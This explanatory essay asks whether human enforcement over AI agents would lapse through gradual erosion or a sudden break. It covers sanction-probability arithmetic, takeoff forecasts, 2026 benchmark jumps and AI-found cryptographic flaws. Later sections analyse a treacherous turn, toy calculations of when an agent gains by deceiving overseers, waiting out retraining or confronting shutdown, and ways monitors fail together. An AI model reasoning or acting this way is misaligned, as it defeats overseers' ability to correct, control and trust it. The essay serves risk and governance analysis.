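# Gradual erosion versus sudden break in human enforcement over AI agents

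## What it means for enforcement over AI agents to lapse

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write and run code, set prices, answer customers and place orders. Laws and company rules limit what agents may do, and developers train agents to follow them. Where the training falls short, enforcement depends on people who can detect violations and respond to them.

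Researchers disagree about how people might lose the ability to enforce rules on AI agents. Some expect a sudden loss, caused by a jump in AI capability or by many agents turning against human rules at the same time. Others expect a slow loss, as institutions hand more work to agents and more violations go unpunished. The two can also combine, when the causes build over years but the failure takes days. Comparing these accounts requires defining enforcement and what would count as its end.

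### The enforcement chain

Enforcement requires someone to detect a violation, attribute it to a party who can answer for it, and then punish that party or stop the agent. Suppose two petrol retailers' pricing agents message each other and agree to keep prices high. A competition authority has to notice the odd prices. It then has to work out whose software set them, which may be hard if each retailer rents its agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model. Finally, it has to fine someone or get the software switched off. If the authority fails at any of these steps, the prices stay high.

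Courts enforce the law on an AI agent through its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, since they do not fine or jail software. Some recent statutes also place duties on developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act on AI and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. It treats liability for harm by agents as an unsolved problem, especially where several agents interact and it is hard to establish when and how something went wrong. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* (2026) that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control.

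How much a rule deters depends on more than the size of the penalty. Call the chance that enforcers detect a given violation, attribute it, and punish or stop it the sanction probability, *p*. If the penalty is *F*, the expected sanction is

*p* × *F*.

A principal who weighs sanctions against gains will comply when the expected sanction exceeds the gain from the violation. For example, with a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, a 20% probability of being sanctioned makes the expected sanction 2, so the principal complies. If that probability drops to 5% while the statute and the fine stay the same, the expected sanction is only 0.5, and the principal gains by violating. The break-even probability is 10%, which is the gain divided by the penalty.

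Since enforcement is a chain, the sanction probability is a product:

*p* = *d* × *a* × *s*,

where *d* is the chance of detection, *a* the chance of attribution once enforcers have detected the violation, and *s* the chance of a sanction once they have attributed it. Values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give the 20% of the example. Now let agents become harder to trace, so that *a* drops to 0.125 while the other two values stay put. The product is 5%. Inspectors detect as many violations as before, and prosecutors are as successful as ever against the parties they can name, yet the rule has stopped deterring. An authority that tracked only its detection rate would see nothing wrong.

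A legislature can try to make up for a low probability with a higher penalty. At 5%, any fine above 20 would restore deterrence in the example, provided the principal can pay it. A shell company with assets of 15 can lose no more than 15, so its expected sanction is at most 0.75, which is below the gain of 1.

The formula also covers only deterrence, which is one part of enforcement. It assumes that someone, normally the principal, responds to expected costs. Whether the agent itself responds to them depends on how its developer built it. A fine changes the agent's conduct only if the principal can still redirect the agent or turn it off. But enforcers can also stop an agent directly. A bank can block a forbidden payment, for example, whatever the agent or its principal expected to happen. Enforcement can therefore survive for a while with weak deterrence if enforcers are good at blocking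 forbidden actions, or with weak blocking if deterrence is strong.

### Hierarchy, anarchy and rules that outlive their force

Scholars of international relations call a system a "hierarchy" if some authority can compel the other members, and an "anarchy" if nobody can. The police can force a citizen to obey a court order, but when a state ignores a treaty, other states may retaliate or let it pass. Anarchy can still be fairly orderly, because states keep many agreements that suit them.

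People today stand above AI agents in a hierarchy. If enforcement lapsed, the relationship would move towards anarchy. People would still deal with agents, and agents might still follow many rules, but nobody could force the agents to follow them.

From here on, a lapse of enforcement means that rules still exist but no longer affect what agents do, and that people cannot readily restore their effect. Losing the power to compel agents does not by itself meet either condition. Agents whose training inclines them to obey might keep obeying for years after people lost the power to force them. That would be anarchy, since no one could compel the agents, but not a lapse. One point of disagreement between the sudden and gradual accounts is how long this could last.

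Under this definition, enforcement can lapse while the law remains in force. The speed limit still applies on a road without cameras or patrols, but most drivers know how far they can exceed it without being penalized. Similarly, officials could keep publishing guidance under an AI statute, and companies could keep filing their annual compliance reports, long after the statute had stopped affecting what any agent does. Detecting a lapse therefore requires looking at what agents do and what happens afterwards to those responsible, rather than at the statute book.

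The distinction between anarchy and hierarchy is cruder than it looks. Donnelly (2023), in *Ordering Principles*, objects to how the theorist Kenneth Waltz used it, because "hierarchy" becomes a leftover category for every order that is not anarchic and lumps together very different arrangements. International systems are anarchic by definition, but most also contain hierarchies. Enforcement over AI agents is likely to be just as mixed. For example, a bank may be able to freeze the account of an agent that runs on servers beyond the reach of any court. A claim that enforcement has lapsed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rules, agents and enforcers it covers.

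### Erosion, break and three different speeds

Gradual erosion is a lapse made up of many small losses, none of them decisive. A sudden break is a lapse that happens faster than institutions can respond. The first term describes what the lapse consists of and the second describes its speed, so one lapse can be both. For example, a long series of small losses could weaken enforcement so much that what remains collapses within a week.

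Whether a failure is gradual or sudden also depends on how fast the responding institution can act. A stock exchange can halt trading in seconds, but a parliament may need two years to amend an act. A failure spread over six months would leave the exchange time to respond, but could be over before the parliament changed the law.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish how fast the causes build, how fast enforcement fails, and how fast people notice. These speeds differed in a stock market crash that Chin (2025) uses as a precedent in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. On 6 May 2010, the leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, wiping out almost a trillion dollars of market value on the way. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading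 algorithms that followed it. The market had shifted to such algorithms over years, but the fall took minutes. Traders saw prices drop at once, though it took an investigation to establish why.

This "Flash Crash" was the failure of a market, not a lapse of law enforcement, but Chin classifies it as *gradual* loss of control because the algorithms had spread slowly. Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973. Both events would count as sudden if classified by how quickly the system failed. Chin compares risks along seven dimensions, such as intent and the number of agents involved, but speed is not one of them. In that scheme, sudden loss of control differs from gradual mainly in being caused by a single capable AI system rather than many interacting ones.

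A lapse in enforcement can go unnoticed for a long time, however quickly it happens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) supports incident reporting but warns that the gravest incidents after deployment may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. These three tasks match the enforcement chain almost exactly. If detection fails, fewer violations are recorded, and the record looks the same as it would if agents had become more law-abiding.

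A gradual erosion of enforcement can feel like a sudden break when people notice it late. A regulator who learns in March that the agency's tracing tools have been useless for two years will say that enforcement failed in March. The date of discovery is almost irrelevant to anyone studying the causes, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to intervene, because nobody repairs a failure they have not noticed.

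### How the existing distinctions differ

Two older pairs of terms cover related ideas, and writers often treat them as versions of the contrast between gradual and sudden. One pair comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls a risk "decisive" if it consists in an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, where the damage reaches every part of society at once and accelerates in one direction. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller disruptions from many AI systems with local effects build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. These disruptions spread along particular routes between sectors and pile up as they interact.

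Speed is only part of the difference between decisive and accumulative catastrophes, because an accumulative catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense has slow causes and a fast ending. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists both under the heading of speed, next to the work of Kulveit and co-authors on gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh is also writing about the end or permanent ruin of civilisation, whereas enforcement over agents could lapse without either.

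The other pair comes from the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025). Loss of control is "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. It is "passive" when people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or when they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can push companies and governments to do more of this than they would otherwise choose. The report called Kasirzadeh's pair a related distinction and noted that the field had no standard terms. The 2026 report covers active loss of control and discusses the passive kind mostly in a section on human autonomy.

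| Pair of terms | What separates the two | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion, sudden break | Many small losses, or a failure that outruns institutions | The effect of rules on agents |
| Accumulative, decisive (Kasirzadeh) | Source, spread and development of the damage | Humanity's survival or its long-term potential |
| Passive, active (*International AI Safety Report*) | Whether AI systems work against human control | The ability to oversee, adjust or halt AI systems |

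Both passive and active loss of enforcement can be gradual or sudden. Agents could actively undermine oversight little by little, with each new version concealing slightly more from its monitors than the last. Passive loss could be sudden if every financial regulator in a country let the same AI system choose which cases to open. One faulty update could then stop the flow of cases overnight, without any AI system resisting oversight.

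The two safety reports also differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. The 2025 edition required that people have "no clear path to regaining control", while the 2026 edition requires that regaining it be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference between costly and impossible recovery, because responders can plan only for the former. The definition of a lapse, which includes the word "readily", sets a lower bar than either edition. It covers a loss of enforcement that a government could reverse with five years of effort, and most of what regulators can usefully discuss concerns lapses like this, which are difficult but possible to reverse.

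In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object, more basically, that the literature discusses losing control without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees and is relative to who has it and at what level, so a department can lose it while the company keeps it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. One of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges would be less able to do justice although no AI system had gained power over them.

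They seem clearly right on that last point. They describe a controller as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which resembles enforcement's chain of detection, attribution and sanction. Too many cases can overwhelm such a loop even without an adversary. A definition of lapse that required agents to seize something would exclude such failures.

The expected sanction can account for lapse being a matter of degree. A single violation is deterred only if the expected sanction exceeds the gain from it, but gains differ between violations, so overall compliance falls gradually as sanctions become less likely. Suppose the penalty is always 10 and the gains from different violations are spread evenly between 0 and 5. At a sanction probability of 20%, the expected sanction is 2, which deters two violations in five. At 5%, it is 0.5, which deters one in ten. "Lapse" refers to the low end of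 this decline, where the expected sanction deters few or no violations.

Chin and colleagues are less helpful on severity. They hold that loss-of-control scenarios, as they define them, have existed for a long time, and their examples range from radicalised social media users to an airline chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. A regulator cannot use a concept that wide to identify which losses will be hard to reverse. The definition of a lapse therefore has to keep its second condition, that people cannot readily restore the rules' effect.

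### Three test cases

An agency can investigate companies whose AI agents break consumer law. It opens 400 cases one year, 90 the next and none in the third. Inspectors still receive complaints, and the statute has not changed. The probability of a sanction is now close to zero, so the rule will soon stop affecting principals who obeyed it out of fear. Whether this is a lapse depends on the second condition. If a new director could reopen the files next month with the same staff, enforcement is dormant but has not yet lapsed.

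The longer enforcement lapses, the harder it is to restore. Investigators leave for other jobs, companies delete old logs, and competitors who obeyed the rule go out of business or start to break it. By the fifth year, an agency director who wants to enforce the rule again may have nobody who can trace an agent's actions, and the industry may depend on the forbidden practice. This erosion is gradual, and no date marks its completion. The rule may keep some force after the agency has given up if consumers can sue or a payment company drops offenders.

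*Monitoring fails for one day.* A cloud provider's monitoring of the agents on its servers stops at midnight and resumes 24 hours later. The failure is abrupt and happens faster than most institutions could react, but it is not a sudden break. A sudden break is a kind of lapse, and enforcement has not lapsed here because the engineers restored it within a day. The probability of sanction for that day may not even have been zero, since investigators can find violations afterwards if the servers kept logs.

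Uuk and colleagues use a classification from work by Stix and others that makes the same separation. It grades loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A severe but short-lived incident counts as "bounded" loss of control, and only one that is both severe and persistent counts as "strict". The outage would become a break, even if it lasted no longer, if something irreversible happened during the day, for example if agents copied themselves to machines outside the provider's reach or altered the monitoring software so that it could no longer detect their actions once restored.

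*An agent cannot be shut down but breaks no rule.* A logistics company finds that its scheduling agent has spread across so many systems that nobody can turn it off, but the agent still schedules deliveries lawfully. This counts as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, includes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Enforcement, as defined here, has not lapsed, because the agent still follows the rules.

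That verdict is uncomfortable because only half of the last part of the chain remains. Officials can still punish the company, but neither they nor the company can stop the agent. If the agent began to break the law tomorrow, the company would be fined but would have no way to comply. The case also depends on what the rules require. If a law requires operators to keep a working off switch, the company is already in violation, and a regulator can act against it before the agent does anything wrong. Without such a law, nobody may notice that the switch doesn't work until someone has a reason to try it.

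## Would a jump in AI capability end enforcement abruptly?

The best-known case for a sudden break starts from a difference in ability. To enforce a rule on an AI agent, people need a capability margin, which is the lead that overseers, with their tools, hold over the agents they must detect and stop. An auditor has such a margin if an agent cannot write false logs good enough to fool both the auditor and the auditor's software. The argument has three premises:

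1. Enforcement rests on a capability margin.
2. A single new generation of AI models could erase that margin.
3. Institutions cannot rebuild the margin, or replace it with something else, in the time they would have.

Even if humans lost the power to compel AI agents, enforcement would lapse only if someone exploited that loss. Some principals already want to evade rules, so part of the motive exists regardless of what the agents themselves would choose to do, or when.

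### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed at which an AI system improves as

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is the difficulty of improving it. While people do the research, *O* grows slowly. Once the system does most of the research itself, *O* grows along with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if *R* falls, it grows faster still.

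According to Bostrom, people could do almost nothing if such a rise took minutes to days. If it took months or years, they could use existing institutions but would lack the time to build new ones. This second case matters most for enforcement, because regulators would have to manage with the powers, staff and tools they held at the start.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that danger comes at thresholds of ability instead of growing in proportion to it. Primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon, and they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence likewise would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They are also pessimistic about institutions. NASA's engineers could trace the Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes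 because they understood every component, whereas AI developers who see bad behaviour mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. They also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after the COVID pandemic, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about human extinction, but an argument about enforcement needs much weaker assumptions. A competition authority loses its advantage over pricing agents as soon as they can collude without leaving evidence it can find, which does not require superintelligence. This weaker version is easier to believe, but people would also have a better chance of recovering from the loss it describes.

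### How smooth progress can have abrupt effects

The margin can shrink steadily and still disappear quickly. Suppose five independent checks could catch a trading agent's forbidden trade: the developer's monitor, the principal's audit, the exchange's surveillance, the bank's controls and the regulator's inspection. If each catches a violation with probability *q*, the share that passes all five is (1 − *q*)⁵. The last column below uses the earlier example, with a penalty of 10, a gain of 1 from violating, and a 25% chance that a detected violation ends in a sanction.

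| Chance that each check catches a violation | Share passing all five checks | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.02 |
| 5% | 77% | 0.6 |

Each percentage point of detection lost lets through more additional violations than the one before. When the detection rate of every check falls from 50% to 49%, about an additional 0.3% of all violations get through, but a fall from 10% to 9% lets through about an additional 3.4%, ten times as much. The principal's decision changes even more abruptly. The principal complies at 10%, where the expected sanction still just exceeds the gain, but does better by violating at 9%, where the expected sanction is 0.94.

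This calculation doesn't account for how quickly the checks weaken. If they took ten years to weaken, regulators would have ten years to notice. A sudden break requires a new model that weakens all five checks within months.

Repeated violations are also easier to catch. If each of five checks has a 10% chance of catching a violation, a single violation has a 59% chance of passing them all, but ten in a row have only about a 0.5% chance, assuming the checks are independent each time. A company that depended on thousands of small violations would still be caught. The capability-jump argument is therefore strongest for acts that need to succeed only once and cannot be undone, such as an agent copying itself to servers beyond its owner's reach.

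All these figures assume that the checks fail independently. Real checks can have correlated failures, where many fail at once because they share a model, a flaw or a signal. If all five checks ran on the same AI model and missed the same violations, they would catch no more than a single check, and 50% of violations would pass instead of 3%. In a milder case, where a fifth of violations exploit a flaw common to all the checks and the checks are independent for the rest, 22.5% pass. Adding five more checks with the same flaw lowers this only to 20.1%. An agent that discovered such a flaw could go from near-certain detection to near-certain success without any check weakening first.

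Correlation between checks can also help. If one check caught half of all violations and a second caught the other half, together they would catch them all.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

Forecasters call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it a "takeoff". Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, argued in a 2018 essay that it would probably be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already valuable, and competitors will have improved on it many times. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his test for a continuous takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

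If he is right, enforcers will meet many weaker versions of a dangerous agent before the dangerous one, and can improve their methods on those. This is the best reason to doubt that one model generation could erase the margin, but it does not establish that enforcers will have much time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The review points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the slope of Mount Everest. A parliament that needs two years to amend an act could do so only once in those three years.

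Economic statistics might not give much warning either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but accounts for little of total output until it is close to transforming everything. Christiano's doubling test could then fail even though AI had advanced without a jump.

Christiano's forecasts have since become much more urgent. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He also thought risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for people to notice things going wrong and respond. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth". Both sides of the old dispute now take seriously a transition too fast for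 legislation, and their remaining disagreement that bears on enforcement is mostly about whether people will get useful practice on weaker agents first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

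Other forecasters are less sure. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures update, puts the same chance at more than 50%.

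None of these forecasts is about enforcement. A laboratory could have superhuman AI researchers while every agent on the market still ran on an older model. The margin over those agents would not change until the laboratory released the new model or someone stole it. The forecasting error may be more relevant to the third premise. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration this large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model. An agency that had planned around their forecast would have been unprepared, and few agencies follow the field as closely as they do.

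### What the 2026 benchmark jump measured

Test scores in 2026 look like direct evidence of a jump in capability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best score on the standard setup rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in early July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

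The software around a model accounts for much of its score. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special setup to reach 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In July, OpenAI had argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a common setup as the fair way to compare companies (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

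Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

The models themselves improved less abruptly than the standard scores suggest, since much of the ability that appeared in those scores in the autumn was already there in July. But this strengthens the evidence that capability can jump between releases. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol on those games in its ordinary setup would have recorded 13%, and anyone with better software could then have raised the score to 95% using the same model. Regulators who review models only at release would miss such a jump.

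Sharp rises in scores can also come from modest gains in reliability at each step. If a task has twenty steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that had to complete twenty steps to escape its monitors.

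ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but also stresses that the ARC-AGI-3 games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The games measure only the agent's ability, while the margin is the difference between the overseers' ability and the agent's. If overseers use the same model to read logs, their ability also rises, and the margin might stay the same or even widen. The games also contain no opponent trying to catch the player. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes research closer to what regulators need to know, which aims to establish how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale.

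### The cryptographic discoveries

Cryptography is a more direct test because enforcement depends on it. Digital signatures help investigators show which agent or company sent an instruction and that nobody has altered the record since. Anyone who could forge them could simultaneously undermine attribution in every system that used the same algorithm.

Researchers published the first notable cryptographic weaknesses that AI found. In July 2026, they used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither result affected systems in use.

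The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent.

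The episode supports the premise that a dangerous ability can appear with little public notice. It gives less support to the premise that institutions are slow. Both companies moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is quick for a change of that size but still takes months. If a hostile group had found a practical attack first, it could have used it throughout those months, and for longer against organisations that switch later.

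The outcome was better than it might have been because the people who made the discoveries reported them and a replacement already existed. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green had called the move to post-quantum algorithms an ideal moment for AI to become good at breaking ciphers (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the same discoveries had come ten years earlier, defenders would have had no finished standards to switch to.

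Neither circumstance is guaranteed to recur. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can. Two days before the statement, Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* (2026) that new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Officials may also struggle to judge what they receive. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a full attack, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code, but a subtle speed-up, such as the AES result, may need review by human experts even when a computer has checked the proof.

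### Defenders with the same models, and agents without resources

The cryptographic case also illustrates the general objection that defenders can use the new models too. After GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold, the company planned to give the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOS* (2026). Such staged access could widen the margin for a while. In an August letter, more than 100 companies wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

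The same signatories warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put at months. A defender has to buy, test and install a tool before it protects anything. ARC Prize lists new OpenAI models on 9 July, 2 September, 29 September and 17 November. At that pace, an agency that took a year to deploy a monitoring tool would be several releases behind the agents it monitored. Using the newest model as the monitor shortens the delay but brings back the risk of correlated failure, since a monitor built on the agent's own model may share its blind spots.

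Defenders' access to new models makes the second premise doubtful for a bank or cloud provider that gets them early and can install them in days. The premise remains plausible for a small consumer agency. A jump might therefore end enforcement of some rules and barely affect enforcement of others.

Another objection is that greater ability alone may not free an agent from enforcement. An agent that outwits every auditor still needs servers to run on and money to pay for them, and it has no legal authority to sign a contract or command an official. Banks can freeze accounts, courts can void contracts, and a data centre's operator can cut the power. They can do this without being cleverer than the agent, though they have to know when to act.

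In the interview with Patel, Christiano replies that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. A capable agent could earn or steal money, rent machines under a false name, and hire people who have the legal standing it lacks. But each of these steps takes time and leaves traces, which gives enforcers more chances to catch the agent than a single act of evasion would.

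An agent already at work inside a company needs fewer of these steps, because its principal has given it access. If agents are only allowed to propose payments, a more capable model will write more persuasive proposals, but a person can still refuse them. The same improvement could be more dangerous if agents hold the payment credentials of thousands of companies, because they could move those companies' money before any bank or court had reason to intervene.

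## Would agents wait and defect together once they could succeed?

An agent that could evade its overseers might still comply. Agents could also defect, meaning start acting against human rules they had been following, without any jump in ability. If thousands defected in the same week, enforcement could break suddenly even though no single agent was hard to stop. The likelihood of this depends on when agents would benefit from defecting and whether many would benefit at the same time.

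### Why an agent might comply until it could win

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its own goals without warning. The argument is that an agent that expects people to correct it for misbehaving has a reason to comply, whatever its goals are, until defection would succeed.

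If that is right, a good record is weak evidence of future compliance. In Bostrom's story, driverless vehicles and military drones cause fewer accidents as they improve, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. That is true of accidents, which come from incompetence, but not of deliberate violations, because a more competent agent has a better chance of getting away with them. A regulator who licensed agents because of their clean records could make the same mistake.

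An agent doesn't need grand ambitions to wait and defect. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes a model, "Alex", that only tries to maximise the reward it gets in training. While people control Alex, its best strategy is to always appear safe, and to deceive them when their errors of judgement mean that deceiving them would increase its reward.

In a toy example, a developer wants an agent to deliver five parcels, one at a time, to depot A, but the agent has acquired the goal of delivering them to depot B. The developer will retrain the agent if it goes to B on either of the first two deliveries, but will not correct it after that. If the agent takes the first parcel to B, the developer retrains it and the other four go to A. If it takes the first two to A, it can take the remaining three to B. Complying at first benefits the agent because the corrections stop. If the developer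 were ready to correct it after every delivery, the agent could take only one parcel to B before being retrained, however long it waited.

The argument therefore assumes quite a lot about the agent:

- It has a goal that lasts beyond the current task and conflicts with what people want.
- It understands that people will correct it, and for what.
- It expects the threat of correction to end, or sees a way to end it.
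- It estimates its own chances of success fairly well.

An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to give up anything now for a benefit next month. Training can't directly punish or reward a goal for effects that come years later, so a long-term goal could survive unnoticed but wouldn't be reinforced for those effects. Commercial pressure may do more to produce long-term goals, since companies want agents that pursue next year's profit. Safety training also teaches agents to consider the distant future, because a safe agent should refuse to help with a bomb that will go off in ten years. None of this shows that long-term goals will conflict with human rules.

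Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might accept termination if it expected its developers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that misled the engineers into trusting their next design. The turn can also happen without earlier deceit. An AI told to make its sponsor happy might behave helpfully for years, then discover that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

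That last case has an everyday parallel in enforcement. A company tells its agent to minimise recorded violations of safety rules, and at first the agent does so by following the rules. Later it learns how to edit the records. It had not planned this in advance, so investigators who searched its history for signs of a plan would find none.

### Acting now or waiting

Waiting has a cost for the agent, because developers retrain models, replace them and cancel projects. Suppose an attempt to escape oversight has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year. Count success as 1 and every other outcome as 0. If the developer is 90% likely to retrain the agent first and replace its goals, waiting is worth

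0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06,

so the agent does better by acting now. If retraining is only 50% likely, waiting is worth 0.3, and the agent waits. The break-even chance of retraining is five in six, or about 83%.

These calculations assume that compliance is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose instead that continued compliance is worth 0.2, a fifth as much as success, whether or not the developer retrains the agent. An attempt now is worth only 0.1, so the agent does better by complying. It may still try in a year, when an attempt would be worth 0.6.

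| Chance of retraining | Value of compliance | Agent's choice | Chance of successful defection | Chance of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | Acts now | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.2 | Waits | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 0 | Waits | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.2 | Waits | 30% | 20% |

Frequent retraining lowers the chance of successful defection from 30% to at most 10%. It may also produce warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger. Giving the agent something to lose further lowers the chance of success, to 6%, and lowers the chance of a failed attempt from 90% to 4%. Overseers would be safer, but they would know less about the agent's goals because they would see fewer failed attempts.

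Retraining creates this urgency only if it changes the agent's goals substantially. Suppose that retraining is 90% likely but would change the goals so little that the retrained agent's success would be worth 0.8 to the original. If compliance is again worth nothing and the retrained agent would also have a 60% chance, waiting is now worth

(0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.49,

far more than the 0.1 from acting now. This is Bostrom's case of the AI that accepts its own termination. A developer who updates models every month but keeps reproducing the same flaw gets little of the protection in the table.

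### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an agent would gain by permanently removing people's ability to shut it down. The agent receives a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. It values a reward one period later at γ times a reward now, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. While it complies, people shut it down with probability *k* in each period. Confrontation costs *C* once and ends that risk. The values of the two options are

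*V*(comply) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *k*)),

*V*(confront) = γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, compliance is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 minus its cost, so the agent would confront people if that cost were less than about 49 periods of reward. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% shutdown risk, would confront them only if the cost were below about 3.7. At γ = 0.5, the agent would not confront people even if the shutdown risk were 50% and confrontation had no cost.

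In the model, confrontation always succeeds and its cost is fixed. Waiting never improves the agent's prospects, so the agent confronts people either immediately or never. The model therefore does not address whether agents would wait until they could succeed. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if an agent became more capable over time.

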